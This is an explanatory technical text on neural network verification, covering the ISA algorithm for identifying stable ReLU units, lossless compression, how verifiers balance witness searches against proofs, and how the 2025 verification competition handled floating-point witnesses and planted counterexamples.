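Only an exact method is sure to settle the units that witness searches and quick bounds leave undecided. The obvious exact method solves separate optimisation problems for every unit. ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), the algorithm that Serra and colleagues published in 2021, replaces them with a single search. It collects witnesses for all the undecided units together and ends with one proof that covers the rest.

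### Two problems per unit

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) handles the units one at a time. Its algorithm, LEO (Lossless Expressiveness Optimization), works from the first layer to the last. For each unit, it uses an MILP solver to maximise the pre-activation and then minimise it.

Only the signs of these two values matter, so LEO stops the solver once the sign is certain. It does this with a callback, a function that the solver runs whenever it makes progress.

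A network of N units still needs up to 2N solver runs. On MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers, LEO took about 28 seconds when each layer had 25 units, 103 to 112 seconds with 50 units, and 385 to 456 seconds with 100. Each doubling of the width doubled the number of problems, made the second-layer problems larger, and increased the total time about fourfold. Most of the time was spent on the second layer, where each problem has to include the on/off states of the first layer.

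### What the separate problems have in common

ISA rests on three observations about these problems.

To test U, V and W, LEO gives the solver the same constraints on x1, x2, a, b and c up to six times, changing only the quantity to maximise or minimise. If the solver establishes in one run that a and b can't both be positive, it has to work that out again in the next.

Disproving that a unit is stable is easier than proving it. A disproof needs only one pair of inputs that shows the unit is unstable, and a single input can be half of such a pair for many units at once.

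**Feasible solutions are easy to find for the MILP of a neural network**, although for MILPs in general it is NP-complete to decide whether one exists. We can choose any allowed input and run the network, which gives valid values for all the other variables. Serra and Ramalingam had already noted this in their work on counting the linear pieces of a network.

### The joint problem

ISA keeps two lists of units:

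- P contains the units that no input has activated so far.
- Q contains the units that no input has made inactive so far.

P lists the units that might be stably inactive, and Q lists the units that might be stably active. The search removes a unit from P when an input activates it, and from Q when an input makes it inactive. A unit in neither list has a witness pair, so it is unstable.

The MILP describes the whole network, with a variable zᵢ that is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if it is inactive. ISA adds a variable pᵢ for each unit in P and a variable qᵢ for each unit in Q:

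maximise Σ pᵢ + Σ qᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ zᵢ and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1 − zᵢ.

If an input activates unit i, then zᵢ = 1 and pᵢ can rise to 1. Otherwise pᵢ must be 0. The variable qᵢ works the same way for inactive states. The maximum is therefore the largest number of unseen states that a single input can produce. The solver doesn't need to treat pᵢ and qᵢ as whole-number variables, because maximisation pushes each up to its limit, which is always 0 or 1. This leaves one binary variable per unit, the same as in the plain encoding.

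**If the maximum is 0, every unit in P is stably inactive and every unit in Q is stably active.** Suppose some unit i in P were active for an allowed input. Running the network on that input would give a feasible solution with zᵢ = 1. Nothing else limits pᵢ, so we could set pᵢ to 1. The total would then be at least 1, which contradicts the maximum of 0. The argument for Q is the same with "inactive" in place of "active".

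**Sorting N units takes at most N + 1 solves.** At the start, all N units are in both lists, so there are 2N unseen states. Any input shows one state of each unit, so the first solve leaves N unseen states. Every later solve either finds at least one more unseen state or has a maximum of 0, which ends the search. If N later solves find one state each, both lists are empty and the search ends.

This only cuts LEO's 2N solves by about half, and each problem now includes every layer, so the worst-case count explains little of ISA's speed. More of that speed comes from inputs that show many unseen states at once, and from not having to complete most of the solves.

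Serra and Ramalingam point out that when a pre-activation is exactly 0, the encoding allows zᵢ to be either 0 or 1. If V's bias were −1, V's pre-activation would reach 0 at (1, 0) but never exceed it. V would be stably inactive, yet the solver could set its z to 1, and ISA would then remove V from P. This error is harmless for compression because it only leaves in the network a unit that could have been removed.

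### One run of the solver

ISA can use any solution with a positive total, because it shows at least one new state, even if another input would have shown more. Only the last solve must be exact, because proving that the maximum is 0 requires an exhaustive search. If every unit is unstable, even that solve is unnecessary, because both lists are empty once the last witness is found.

Starting the solver again after each discovery would discard its previous work. ISA avoids this with a lazy constraint callback, a feature that MILP solvers provide for problems with too many constraints to list in advance. Programs for the travelling salesman problem, for example, add some constraints only when a proposed route violates them. ISA uses the callback as follows:

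1. The solver finds a feasible solution and passes it to the callback.
2. The callback reads the state of every unit and removes units from P and Q accordingly.
3. For each new state, it adds a constraint that fixes the corresponding pᵢ or qᵢ at 0.
4. The solver continues with the same search tree.

The solver's earlier upper bounds remain valid, because an extra constraint cannot raise the maximum. The states shown by the solution it has just found no longer count toward the total, so the best accepted total stays at 0. The solver can therefore close a branch only after showing that the branch contains no unseen state. When it has closed all the branches, the maximum is 0 and the remaining units are stable.

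Serra and Ramalingam had used a similar callback to estimate how many on/off patterns a network has. Their callback added random constraints until no patterns were left. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns on average, so the number of constraints added gives a probabilistic lower bound on the number of patterns. Earlier methods of this kind for logic formulas called the solver again for each number of constraints they tested.

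ISA also needs a steady supply of inputs, which it gets from the linear relaxation that the solver computes at each node of its search tree. The relaxed solution usually has units partly on and partly off, but its input values are ordinary. ISA runs the network on those inputs and gives the solver the actual activations as a feasible solution. These inputs probably work better than random ones because the relaxation favours inputs that seem likely to show many unseen states.

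### The search on the example network

Suppose the training data for the example network consists of the points (0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5). The table shows how P and Q change.

| Step | New states | P afterwards | Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | a, b, c, U, V, W | a, b, c, U, V, W |
| Data point (0.2, 0.3) | b active; all others inactive | a, c, U, V, W | b |
| Data point (0.6, 0.5) | a and c active; b inactive | U, V, W | empty |
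| Solver finds (1, 0) | V active | U, W | empty |
| Solver proves a maximum of 0 | none | U, W (both stable) | empty |

The two data points show both states of a, b and c. If the second point had been (1, 0.05), the data pass would also have shown V's active state and left only U and W.

After the data pass, the solver maximises p_U + p_V + p_W. With constants from interval arithmetic, the relaxation gives a total of 2⅔ at every point where x1 is at least 0.7, with V and W counted as fully active and U as two-thirds active. Linear programming solvers usually return a corner of the feasible region, and here that corner could have the input (1, 0). Running the network on this input gives V = 0.1, U = −0.5 and W = −0.2. The only new state is V being active, so the callback fixes p_V at 0. The solver could equally have returned a corner with the input (1, 1), which shows no new states.

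The relaxation now gives 1⅔, from two-thirds for U and 1 for W, and the solver has to split into cases to bring this down to 0:

- If U is active, a + b must be at least 1.5. The relaxation already limits a + b to 1, so this case is impossible.
- If U is inactive and W is active, a + c must be at least 1.2. The three cases for a and c in the previous section each limit a + c to 1, so this is impossible too.
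- If both are inactive, p_U and p_W are 0 and so is the total.

These cases cover every input, so the maximum is 0 and both units are stably inactive. For the six units here, LEO could need up to twelve solver runs, while ISA needs two, or one with the callback.

### How fast it is and how far it scales

Serra and colleagues tested ISA on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They started with two hidden layers of 100 units each (2×100), then doubled the width or added a layer until most runs of some MNIST configuration exceeded a three-hour limit. They reached 5×100 and 2×800, whereas LEO's published experiments had stopped at 2×100.

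| Networks compared | Median speed-up over LEO |
|---|---|
| MNIST (the headline figure) | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 183 |
| CIFAR-100 | 137 |
| MNIST, only 2×100, 2×200 and 2×400 | 100 |
| MNIST autoencoders with a strong weight penalty | 159 |

The paper's two figures for MNIST classifiers cover different networks. The figure of 100 is for networks with two hidden layers, and combines medians of 77, 153 and 193 for widths of 100, 200 and 400. An appendix that also includes networks of other depths reports 81, close to the headline figure of 83, which suggests that deeper networks gain less. Autoencoders are networks trained to reproduce their own input.

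On 2×100 networks, the pass over the training data gives a speed-up of only 3.2 times, so most of the total speed-up comes from the joint search.

The running time depends heavily on the strength of the ℓ1 penalty used in training. The table gives averages for 2×400 classifiers on MNIST at five of the nine penalty levels.

| Penalty | Accuracy | ISA's running time | Units removed | Connections removed |
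|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 15 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000075 | 98.23% | 180 s | 8% | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 98.1% | 200 s | 14% | 26% |
| 0.00015 | 98.03% | 29 s | 19% | 34% |
| 0.0002 | 97.87% | about 1,000 s | 18% | 33% |

LEO found no stable units in any of 93 networks trained without a penalty. If the same is true here, ISA can stop without a proof once it has found both states of every unit, which takes 15 seconds. When some units are stable, the search has to end with a proof, and the average time rises to as much as 1,000 seconds. The times don't rise steadily with the penalty, perhaps because smaller weights also narrow the ranges of the pre-activations and make some proofs easier. They also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation as large as the average at the strongest penalty.

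Finding witnesses can be slow too. The 5×100 networks trained without a penalty had no removable units, yet ISA took about 2,000 seconds on average and exceeded the time limit on one of the five networks.

Depth slows ISA more than width does. At a penalty of 0.0002, ISA took about 8 seconds on a 2×200 network and 1,000 seconds on a 4×100 network, although both have 400 units, and one of the five deeper networks timed out. One likely reason is that ISA gets its constants M and μ from interval arithmetic, and these grow quickly from layer to layer.

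The paper's averages exclude runs that timed out, so deep networks typically take longer than the tables suggest. For 5×100 networks on CIFAR-10 at a penalty of 0.00015, only one run in five finished. When ISA runs out of time, the witness pairs it has found are still valid, but it has proved nothing about the units left in P and Q, because one proof has to cover them all. LEO would have settled the units it had finished.

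These times come from a desktop computer with a 4 GB graphics card and the 2020 version of the solver Gurobi. Current hardware and software should be faster, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

### What exact compression removes

Once ISA has classified the units, a companion algorithm called LEO++ deletes or merges the stable ones, one layer at a time. If the weights of a stably active unit i satisfy wᵢ = Σ αⱼwⱼ, where the sum runs over other stably active units in the layer, then its output is

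hᵢ = Σ αⱼhⱼ + (bᵢ − Σ αⱼbⱼ),

and the next layer can compute this itself. If every unit in a layer is stably inactive, the later layers always receive zeros, so the whole network computes a constant.

Merging has contributed little in practice. In the most strongly penalised 2×100 networks of the LEO experiments, 77.5% of units were stable, but LEO could remove only 30.8%, all of them stably inactive. More than 90 units per network were stably active, but none could be merged because their weights were linearly independent. Serra and colleagues suggested training networks to have dependent weights or more negative biases.

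The ISA paper's headline result is that about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections can be removed from large MNIST classifiers with no loss of accuracy. The averages in its appendix are a little lower. LEO++ removed 18% of the units and 31% of the connections from 2×100 networks with an accuracy of 97.91%, compared with 97.92% without a penalty. It removed 40% of the connections only from 2×100 networks whose accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points lower.

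The abstract also reports removing up to 56% of the connections on CIFAR-10 without a loss of accuracy. This appears to refer to 2×100 networks whose average accuracy was 53.6%, slightly below the 54.3% of networks trained without a penalty. In 3×100 networks, accuracy was 53.8% with the penalty and 53.7% without it, and LEO++ removed 22% of the units and 32% of the connections. These networks are all weak image classifiers, and this kind of compression may work differently in better ones.

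Many more units can be removed if the user accepts a less accurate network. In autoencoders with hidden layers of 100, 10 and 100 units, the strongest penalty made 95% of the units removable and cut ISA's running time from 130 seconds to 2.7, but it raised the reconstruction error by about 70%. For each autoencoder design, three or four of the five trained networks had only stable units in their hidden layers.

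Magnitude pruning, the standard alternative, deletes the connections with the smallest weights. Serra and colleagues compared it with deleting the connections of stably inactive units. Because these units are never active, deleting their connections doesn't change the output, even when the weights are large. At the same pruning ratio, magnitude pruning would have kept 18% of these connections on average. Some had such large weights that magnitude pruning would have reached them only after deleting about 99% of all connections.

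Convolutional networks are a harder case because many units share the same weights. If one of these units is stably inactive, a program can skip its computation, but it can't delete the weights that the other units use. Serra and colleagues therefore kept the weights in their test on LeNet and set the outputs of the stably inactive units to 0.

### What came after ISA

Later work has mostly used stability without trying to classify every unit exactly, partly because of the computing time. Plate and colleagues studied how to find the lowest output of a network, using 1,080 small networks with two inputs. They used the linear relaxation to compute limits for the pre-activations, because earlier work had found that computing exact limits takes more time than it saves. Compared with interval arithmetic, the relaxation cut the width of the ranges roughly in half and raised the share of units proved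 stable by 5.5 percentage points. Among the networks they could solve with both sets of limits, the solving time fell by 43% (a geometric mean).

A compressed network can save a little time on every use, so the time spent on the proof can be recovered over many uses. Someone who wants only one answer from a network has to recover that time in a single computation.

Plate and colleagues also have a way to reduce the constants that probably slow ISA down in deep networks. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, changes neither the network's function nor the sign of any pre-activation, so a stable unit remains stable. They choose the values of c that make the weights as small as possible overall. In a network with ten hidden layers, combining this rescaling with the relaxation removed any clear sign of exponential growth in the hidden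 layers' limits. Both steps could run before ISA to give it tighter constants.

Verifiers can use an incomplete list of stable units, because an undecided unit slows verification but doesn't make the answer wrong. Tsay fixes the state of each unit that quick bounds prove stable, so the MILP needs a binary variable only for the others. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* merges stably active units instead of deleting them, because deletion would require new connections that skip a layer. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) also removes stable units, for a method based on semidefinite programming. In that method, replacing an active unit with its weighted sum can create new products of variables, so the paper adds a bound to handle them and keeps the active units of the penultimate layer.

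ISA's lists can't include most of the units that *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* finds to be stable after case splits, because a unit that is stable in one branch of the search may be unstable on the whole domain.

Sometimes a unit's weights and bias are enough to prove that it is stable. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* considers units that receive only non-negative values. If such a unit's weights and bias are also non-negative, its weighted sum can never be negative, so the unit is stably active for any input. Together, these units contribute a linear function plus a constant to each output. The paper shows that K + 1 ReLUs can compute the linear part exactly for K outputs, no matter how many units there were. Checking the signs of the weights and bias requires no search, but it misses every stable unit that has a negative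 weight or bias.

Other methods are inexact. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* adjusts biases so that almost stable units become stable, then merges units with similar activation patterns. This made its design-optimisation problems 40% to 50% faster to solve and needed no retraining, but the new network only approximates the old one. Like ISA, *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) uses the fact that a ReLU unit can behave linearly. It removes such a unit and adjusts the next layer's weights and biases to account for the unit's inputs.

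The MILP encoding has hardly changed. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) still describes each unit with an output, a complementary output and a binary variable for its state, as LEO and ISA do.

Unlike ISA when it finishes, none of these later methods gives an exact answer for every unit. ISA's published results still date from 2021 and cover networks of up to 1,600 units in two layers or 500 in five. The most promising way to extend that range is probably to leave fewer units for the solver to decide. Gradient searches could remove more units from P and Q before the MILP starts, and the bounds that modern verifiers compute on GPUs could prove many of the others stable.

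## How do verifiers of whole networks divide their effort between disproving and proving?

A verifier of a whole network usually has one claim to settle, such as "no allowed change to this photograph alters its label", and nobody knows beforehand whether the claim is true. Searching for a counterexample to a true claim, or for a proof of a false one, wastes time. Leading verifiers therefore start with a quick attempt at both disproving and proving the claim. If both attempts fail, they run a slower method that can do either.

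### Attack, bound, then split

Li and colleagues describe the usual order in α,β-CROWN:

1. A gradient attack searches for a witness. If it finds one, the verifier reports it and stops.
2. The verifier computes bounds over the whole domain without splitting it. If they prove the claim, it stops.
3. Branch and bound cuts the domain into smaller and smaller boxes and computes bounds for each, with a further attack inside each box. It stops when an attack succeeds, when the bounds have proved the claim on every box, or when time runs out. In the last case the answer is "unknown".

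The attack can only disprove the claim, and the bounds in step 2 can only prove it. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, branch and bound can still use them as a starting range for every unit, but a failed attack produces nothing that a proof could use.

In the example network, the claims that U, V and W are never active each end at a different step:

- **V:** the attack that starts at (0.6, 0.5) reaches the witness (1, 0) after five moves.
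- **U:** every attack fails, and then the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of −0.5, which proves the claim.
- **W:** every attack fails and the relaxation gives 0.3, so the verifier has to split the square.

For W, the relaxation gives W ≤ x1 − 0.7, which doesn't contain x2. One of α,β-CROWN's rules is to multiply each input's coefficient in this formula by the width of its range, then cut the input whose product has the largest absolute value. Here that is x1. On the left half of the square the upper limit falls to −0.53, so that half needs no further cuts. On the right half it is 0.13. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.75 gives upper limits of −0.3 and 0, so three boxes are enough. The earlier proof, which cut x2 instead, used four.

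Attacks inside the boxes can find a witness after a search of the whole domain has failed. For example, an attack on V that starts only from the centre of the square never moves, because the gradient there is zero. If the verifier cuts the square at x1 = 0.5 and starts again from the centre of each half, both attacks reach a witness. Li and colleagues give the more general reason that counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region.

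The attack goes first because it is quick compared with branch and bound, which can run for hours. Bound propagation is quicker still. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as one gradient computation, and an attack needs many of those. If an attack takes one second and branch and bound would take 100 seconds on the same problem, attacking first saves time on average when the attack succeeds on more than 1% of problems. A user who is almost sure that the claim is true could skip the attack, and Li and colleagues point out that the framework allows other orders.

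Other tools follow a similar plan. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of NNV, which first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs. If none is a witness, NNV computes a loose enclosure of the possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact one where possible.

When a property consists of several conditions that must all hold, α,β-CROWN puts each on its list of open cases. An input that violates any one condition disproves the property, while a proof has to establish all of them. The tool also accepts conditions joined by "or", but an "or" can't express stability. "y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 0" is true of every input, so the verifier would prove it for any unit. The user has to check separately whether y ≤ 0 for every input and whether y ≥ 0 for every input.

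### Which case to open first

Checking cases in a good order can save a lot of time when the claim is false, but almost none when it is true. Suppose a verifier has 1,000 open cases and needs one second for each. If exactly one contains a witness, a random order takes about 500 seconds on average to reach it, and a perfect order takes one second. If none does, every order takes 1,000 seconds.

Verifying a classifier can be split into one case for each wrong label. A ten-class network is robust around an image if none of the nine wrong labels can win within the allowed change. In 2021, Guo, Wan and colleagues proposed in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* to check the labels one at a time, starting with the one most likely to have a witness. They found that this isn't always the label that the network ranks second on the original image, so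 they rank the labels by an "affinity" score computed from bounds that cover the whole region around the image.

The method works with any verifier that can check one label. If the verifier can't decide a label, the method moves on to the next. A witness for a later label still settles the question, but if the verifier finds none, the answer is "unknown", even if it has ruled out every other label. Guo and colleagues added the method to four existing tools and report speed-ups of up to 218 times when the allowed change is in a reasonable range. The order of the labels should matter most for intermediate changes, because no label has a witness when the change is tiny and nearly every label has one when it is large.

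The tool Oliva, from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), applies the same idea to the cases that branch and bound creates. For each case, let m be the lower limit on the margin by which the property holds. An open case has a negative m. Oliva scores it by

½ · (number of splits so far / number of ReLUs) + ½ · (m / lowest m).

A very negative m suggests that the real outputs may also violate the property. The number of splits matters because each split replaces a relaxed ReLU with an exact one, so if m is still negative after many splits, the looseness of the relaxation is less likely to be the cause. One version of Oliva always explores the branch with the higher score. Another sometimes picks a branch at random, so that a misleading score does not keep it in the wrong part of the search, and does this less often as the search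 goes on.

The experiments covered 690 robustness problems on five image classifiers with 512 to 6,756 units, and each run had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The baseline used the same bounds and rule for choosing which ReLU to split as the greedy version, but opened cases in the order they arose. The table shows the greedy version's speedup over this baseline.

| Network | Slowest case | Median | Fastest case |
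|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 22 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 1.07 | 6.93 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.01 | 2.80 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.81 | 2.95 | 68 |

The randomised version reached a speed-up of 25 times on MNIST, but the median speed-up over all networks was 2.2 times for both versions. The largest speed-ups occurred where the baseline took about 1,000 seconds, which was the time limit.

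The paper also separates the results by outcome. On problems where both tools found a witness, the greedy version's median speed-up was about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. On problems that both tools proved, Oliva and the baseline took about the same time. We should expect this, because the splitting rule depends only on the current case, so a proof requires the same set of cases in whatever order the verifier opens them.

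The greedy version solved 539 of the 690 problems, and the baseline solved 276. Since the order hardly affects proofs, most of the additional problems probably had witnesses. Neither program starts with a gradient attack, which might have found some of these witnesses sooner. NeuralSAT, which did start with an attack, solved 343 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 307. Both of these tools are designed to use GPUs but ran on an eight-core processor, so the comparison probably understates what they can do.

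A score can also lead a search to try the wrong unit first. Suppose the claim is that neither V nor W is ever active. The relaxation gives W an upper limit of 0.3 and V only 0.1, so a greedy search starts with W. After the first cut, the right half still has a limit of 0.13, which is above V's, so the search proves that W is never active before it turns to V, whose witness disproves the claim. Something similar may explain the worst MNIST result, where Oliva took 50 times as long as the baseline.

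Randomness can help a search find a witness. The paper compares the randomised version with ABONN, an earlier tool whose search follows a fixed policy, on 34 problems that have witnesses. Repeated runs of the randomised version found witnesses for several problems on which ABONN failed, including one where ABONN had no answer even after running past the time limit. Repeated runs don't help in the same way with a proof, because each run has to close all the cases again.

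### Units that become stable during the search

To finish a proof sooner, a verifier must check fewer cases or check each one faster. VeriStable, the tool from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), reduces the number of cases by looking for units that have become stable within the current case, as b does in the example network when a is on. The verifier then doesn't need to split that case on those units. Finding them early saves more work, because each avoided split can halve the number of cases below that point.

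Testing every undecided unit exactly would take too long, so VeriStable selects at most 64 whose upper or lower limit is closest to 0. For each one, it first uses a solver to tighten whichever limit is closer to 0. In the paper's small example, bound propagation puts one unit between −0.16 and 0.9. The solver raises the lower limit to 0, which proves that the unit is always on, so VeriStable doesn't need to tighten the upper limit. If the lower limit had stayed negative, VeriStable would have tried to tighten the upper one too.

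Witnesses could save some of this work. If a unit is active on any input from the current case, its upper limit can never fall to 0, so only its lower limit can still prove it stable. Tightening the upper limit might still improve later bounds, however.

The paper tested each part of VeriStable on 51 hard problems, all true claims that needed a proof. The starting point was NeuralSAT, which already recorded the combinations of unit states it had ruled out to avoid examining them again. VeriStable adds stability checks, parallel search and restarts. A restart begins the splitting again with a different choice of units but keeps the recorded combinations.

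| Version | Problems proved in 900 seconds |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With stability checks | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| With parallel search and stability checks | 38 |
| With all three | 48 |

Stability checks led to two more proofs on their own and 24 more when added to a parallel search. According to the paper, they narrow the tree of cases, so a parallel search covers more of it at each step. The checks were most effective early in the search, when each success removes the most cases.

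Restarts added another ten proofs. This doesn't contradict Oliva's result, because Oliva changes only the order in which the verifier examines the cases, while a restart changes the cases themselves by changing which units the verifier splits.

On a wider set of 580 problems with known answers, VeriStable produced 440 proofs and 136 witnesses, compared with 371 and 135 for NeuralSAT. The improvements brought 69 more proofs but only one more witness, because NeuralSAT had already found witnesses for all but one of the problems known to have them.

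NeuralSAT's team now lists the VeriStable paper among the work behind its tool, which came second in the 2025 competition. The *Clip-and-Verify* method in α,β-CROWN also tightens the limits on individual units after each split. Li and colleagues note that cutting the input domain makes ReLUs much more likely to become stable, so even a verifier that never splits on units benefits.

The Relusplitter benchmark includes networks rewritten to make stable units unstable without changing the function the network computes. Every witness against the original network is still a witness against the rewritten one, so the change should hinder proofs much more than attacks. In 2025, the tool PyRAT found 16 witnesses and 61 proofs on this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN found 20 witnesses and 151 proofs. These results fit that expectation, though the benchmark also includes the original networks, and PyRAT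 trails by more on proofs than on witnesses in other benchmarks too.

### Witnesses and proofs in the competition

The 2025 competition's regular track had 16 benchmarks. The table gives the counts that Kaulen and colleagues report when they allow for small rounding differences between machines. It leaves out SobolBox, which has no sound method of proof.

| Tool | Witnesses | Proofs | Witnesses, relative to the winner | Proofs, relative to the winner |
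|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 1,082 | 1,493 | 100% | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,370 | 98% | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,072 | 94% | 72% |
| CORA | 946 | 908 | 87% | 61% |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 73% | 54% |
| NNV | 354 | 728 | 33% | 49% |

The winner found more proofs than witnesses. Only false claims have witnesses, so these totals depend on how many true and false claims the organisers included, and they don't show that proofs are easier to find. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 647 of the winner's 1,082 witnesses. Its 1,080 problems involve small text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without safeNLP, the winner's totals would be 435 witnesses and 1,060 proofs.

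Comparing tools on the same problems is more informative. NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum came closer to the winner on witnesses than on proofs, which suggests that proofs distinguish good verifiers from weaker ones better than witnesses do. Without the safeNLP benchmark, the pattern still holds for the first three but reverses for nnenum, which had 34% of the winner's witnesses and 44% of its proofs. The tools entered different numbers of benchmarks, from 11 for nnenum to all 16 for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

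Some benchmark designers also removed problems that were easy to prove or disprove. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they removed problems that a simple bounding method could prove, but kept some with known witnesses. For a benchmark of vision transformers in the extended track, they removed problems that were easy to prove and every problem on which a strong gradient attack succeeded. The winner found 125 proofs and no witnesses on that benchmark. Over all nine benchmarks of the extended track, it found 491 proofs and 115 witnesses, about four proofs per witness, compared with 1.4 on the regular track.

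The SAT ReLU benchmark allows a more direct comparison, because it translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks. A satisfiable formula gives a network with a witness, and an unsatisfiable one requires a proof. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems. The others did much better on witnesses:

| Tool | Witnesses, of 50 | Proofs, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 50 | 9 |
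| nnenum | 35 | 9 |
| NNV | 16 | 2 |

But the two halves are probably not equally hard. The random formulas have between one and five clauses per variable. Those with few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable, often in many ways, and large unsatisfiable formulas come mainly from the top of the range.

The VeriStable paper uses a scoring scheme, proposed for the 2023 competition, that gave ten points for a proof and one for a witness. The scheme's designers seem to have considered witnesses easier to find. The 2025 competition gave ten points for either.

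Proofs have become much faster on some older problems. Verification times for the ACAS Xu benchmark originally ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems under a limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 witnesses.

Witnesses aren't easier to find than proofs for every tool. On the CORA benchmark of image classifiers, nnenum found 19 proofs, close to the winner's 22, but only 4 witnesses against the winner's 131. Its team describes several ways of bounding a network's outputs but no separate attack. The lack of an attack probably explains the gap, since NNV, which tries simulated inputs first, also found 19 proofs but 57 witnesses.

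## How far can a reported witness or proof be trusted?

Anyone can check a witness by running the network on it. Accepting a proof usually means trusting the verifier that produced it, which is a large program that may contain bugs. The rules of the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, reflect this difference. The organisers rarely knew the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to supply a witness. If the witness was valid, the other tool's proof was wrong. Otherwise, the organisers accepted the proof.

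A correct answer of either kind earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool lost points on average by answering when it was less than 93.75% sure. But a false proof was penalized only if a valid witness contradicted it, so a proof listed as "correct" in the competition's tables is one that no valid witness contradicted.

The organisers ignored the outputs that tools reported with their witnesses and ran the network on the inputs themselves. This kind of check also catches ordinary programming mistakes. In 2026, a last-minute bug made the tool Agate report invalid witnesses, as its developer explains in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

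### Witnesses that depend on the machine

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. This rounding can make the result depend on the order of the operations. Suppose a unit's weighted sum has the terms 1, 10^(−8) and −1. Adding them from left to right gives 0, because 1 + 10^(−8) rounds to 1. Adding 1 and −1 first gives 10^(−8), which makes the unit active. Processors and software libraries differ in the order they use, so an input can be a witness on one machine and not on another.

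Kaulen and colleagues found such witnesses in 2025 and had not noticed the problem in earlier competitions. They scored the results under two rules. The strict rule required a witness to violate the property when the organisers ran it, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10^(−6). The table shows how many answers counted as wrong, including claimed violations without a witness.

| Tool | Wrong or missing, no tolerance | Wrong or missing, with tolerance | Benchmark with the additional errors |
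|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

The more lenient test for witnesses produced more errors because it exposed false proofs. Suppose one tool reports a proof and another supplies a witness that misses the forbidden region by 10^(−7) on the organisers' machine. Under the strict rule, the witness is invalid and the first tool earns 10 points for its proof. With the tolerance, the witness is valid and the first tool loses 150 points. Each tool was credited with the same number of witnesses under both rules, so the tolerance only affected which proofs were overturned.

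SobolBox had by far the most additional errors. It treats a failed search as a proof, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, it had 795 proofs under the strict rule, but 382 of them counted as errors with the tolerance. Its score on that benchmark fell from 6,950 points to −54,170. On CIFAR-100, NNV ranked first under the strict rule, with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of those counted as errors and NNV ranked last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

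We know the overturned proofs on SoundnessBench were false because every property in the 2025 version had a planted witness. Under the strict rule, CORA and NeuralSAT still earned 300 points for 30 proofs of these false properties.

A tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be rejected. If V's bias were −1.0000005, V would never exceed −0.0000005, so it would be stably inactive. With a tolerance of 10^(−6), the input (1, 0) would still count as a witness that V can be active. PyRAT's two errors could be of this kind.

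The organisers changed the rule for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing a property's constraints changes the problem, so a proof of the original property and a witness against the relaxed one could both be correct. A witness's input must now lie exactly within the allowed domain. If its output violates the property exactly, in a fixed software environment, the witness overturns any contradicting proof. If the output misses by at most 10^(−4), the tool gets its points, but the witness doesn't overturn other tools' proofs. This protects correct proofs, but also false ones when all the known witnesses are borderline. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule can't settle such cases for every implementation.

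The same problem affects any unit whose highest or lowest pre-activation is very close to 0. A search that stops at the first change of sign may return a witness that fails on another machine, so it is safer to continue until the pre-activation is well away from 0. V's witness (1, 0) gives 0.1, more than a million times the rounding error in that sum. If the highest value a search can find is 10^(−8), a compression program should leave the unit in the network. Deleting it would probably have little effect, but the compressed network might no longer be exactly equal to the original.

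### Planting witnesses to catch false proofs

Comparing tools reveals a false proof only if one of them finds a witness. In the 2023 competition, no entrant could refute any property in the benchmark of vision transformers, and the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all of them. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, cite this case as a reason to test verifiers on claims already known to be false. They build the test networks as follows:

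1. Generate random inputs with random labels, and draw a box around each input.
2. For half of the inputs, pick a random point near a corner of the box and assign it the wrong label. A box with 75 inputs has 2^75 corners.
3. Train the network to give this point the wrong label by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks in the rest of the box.
4. Run stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discard the planted witness if any attack succeeds in its box.

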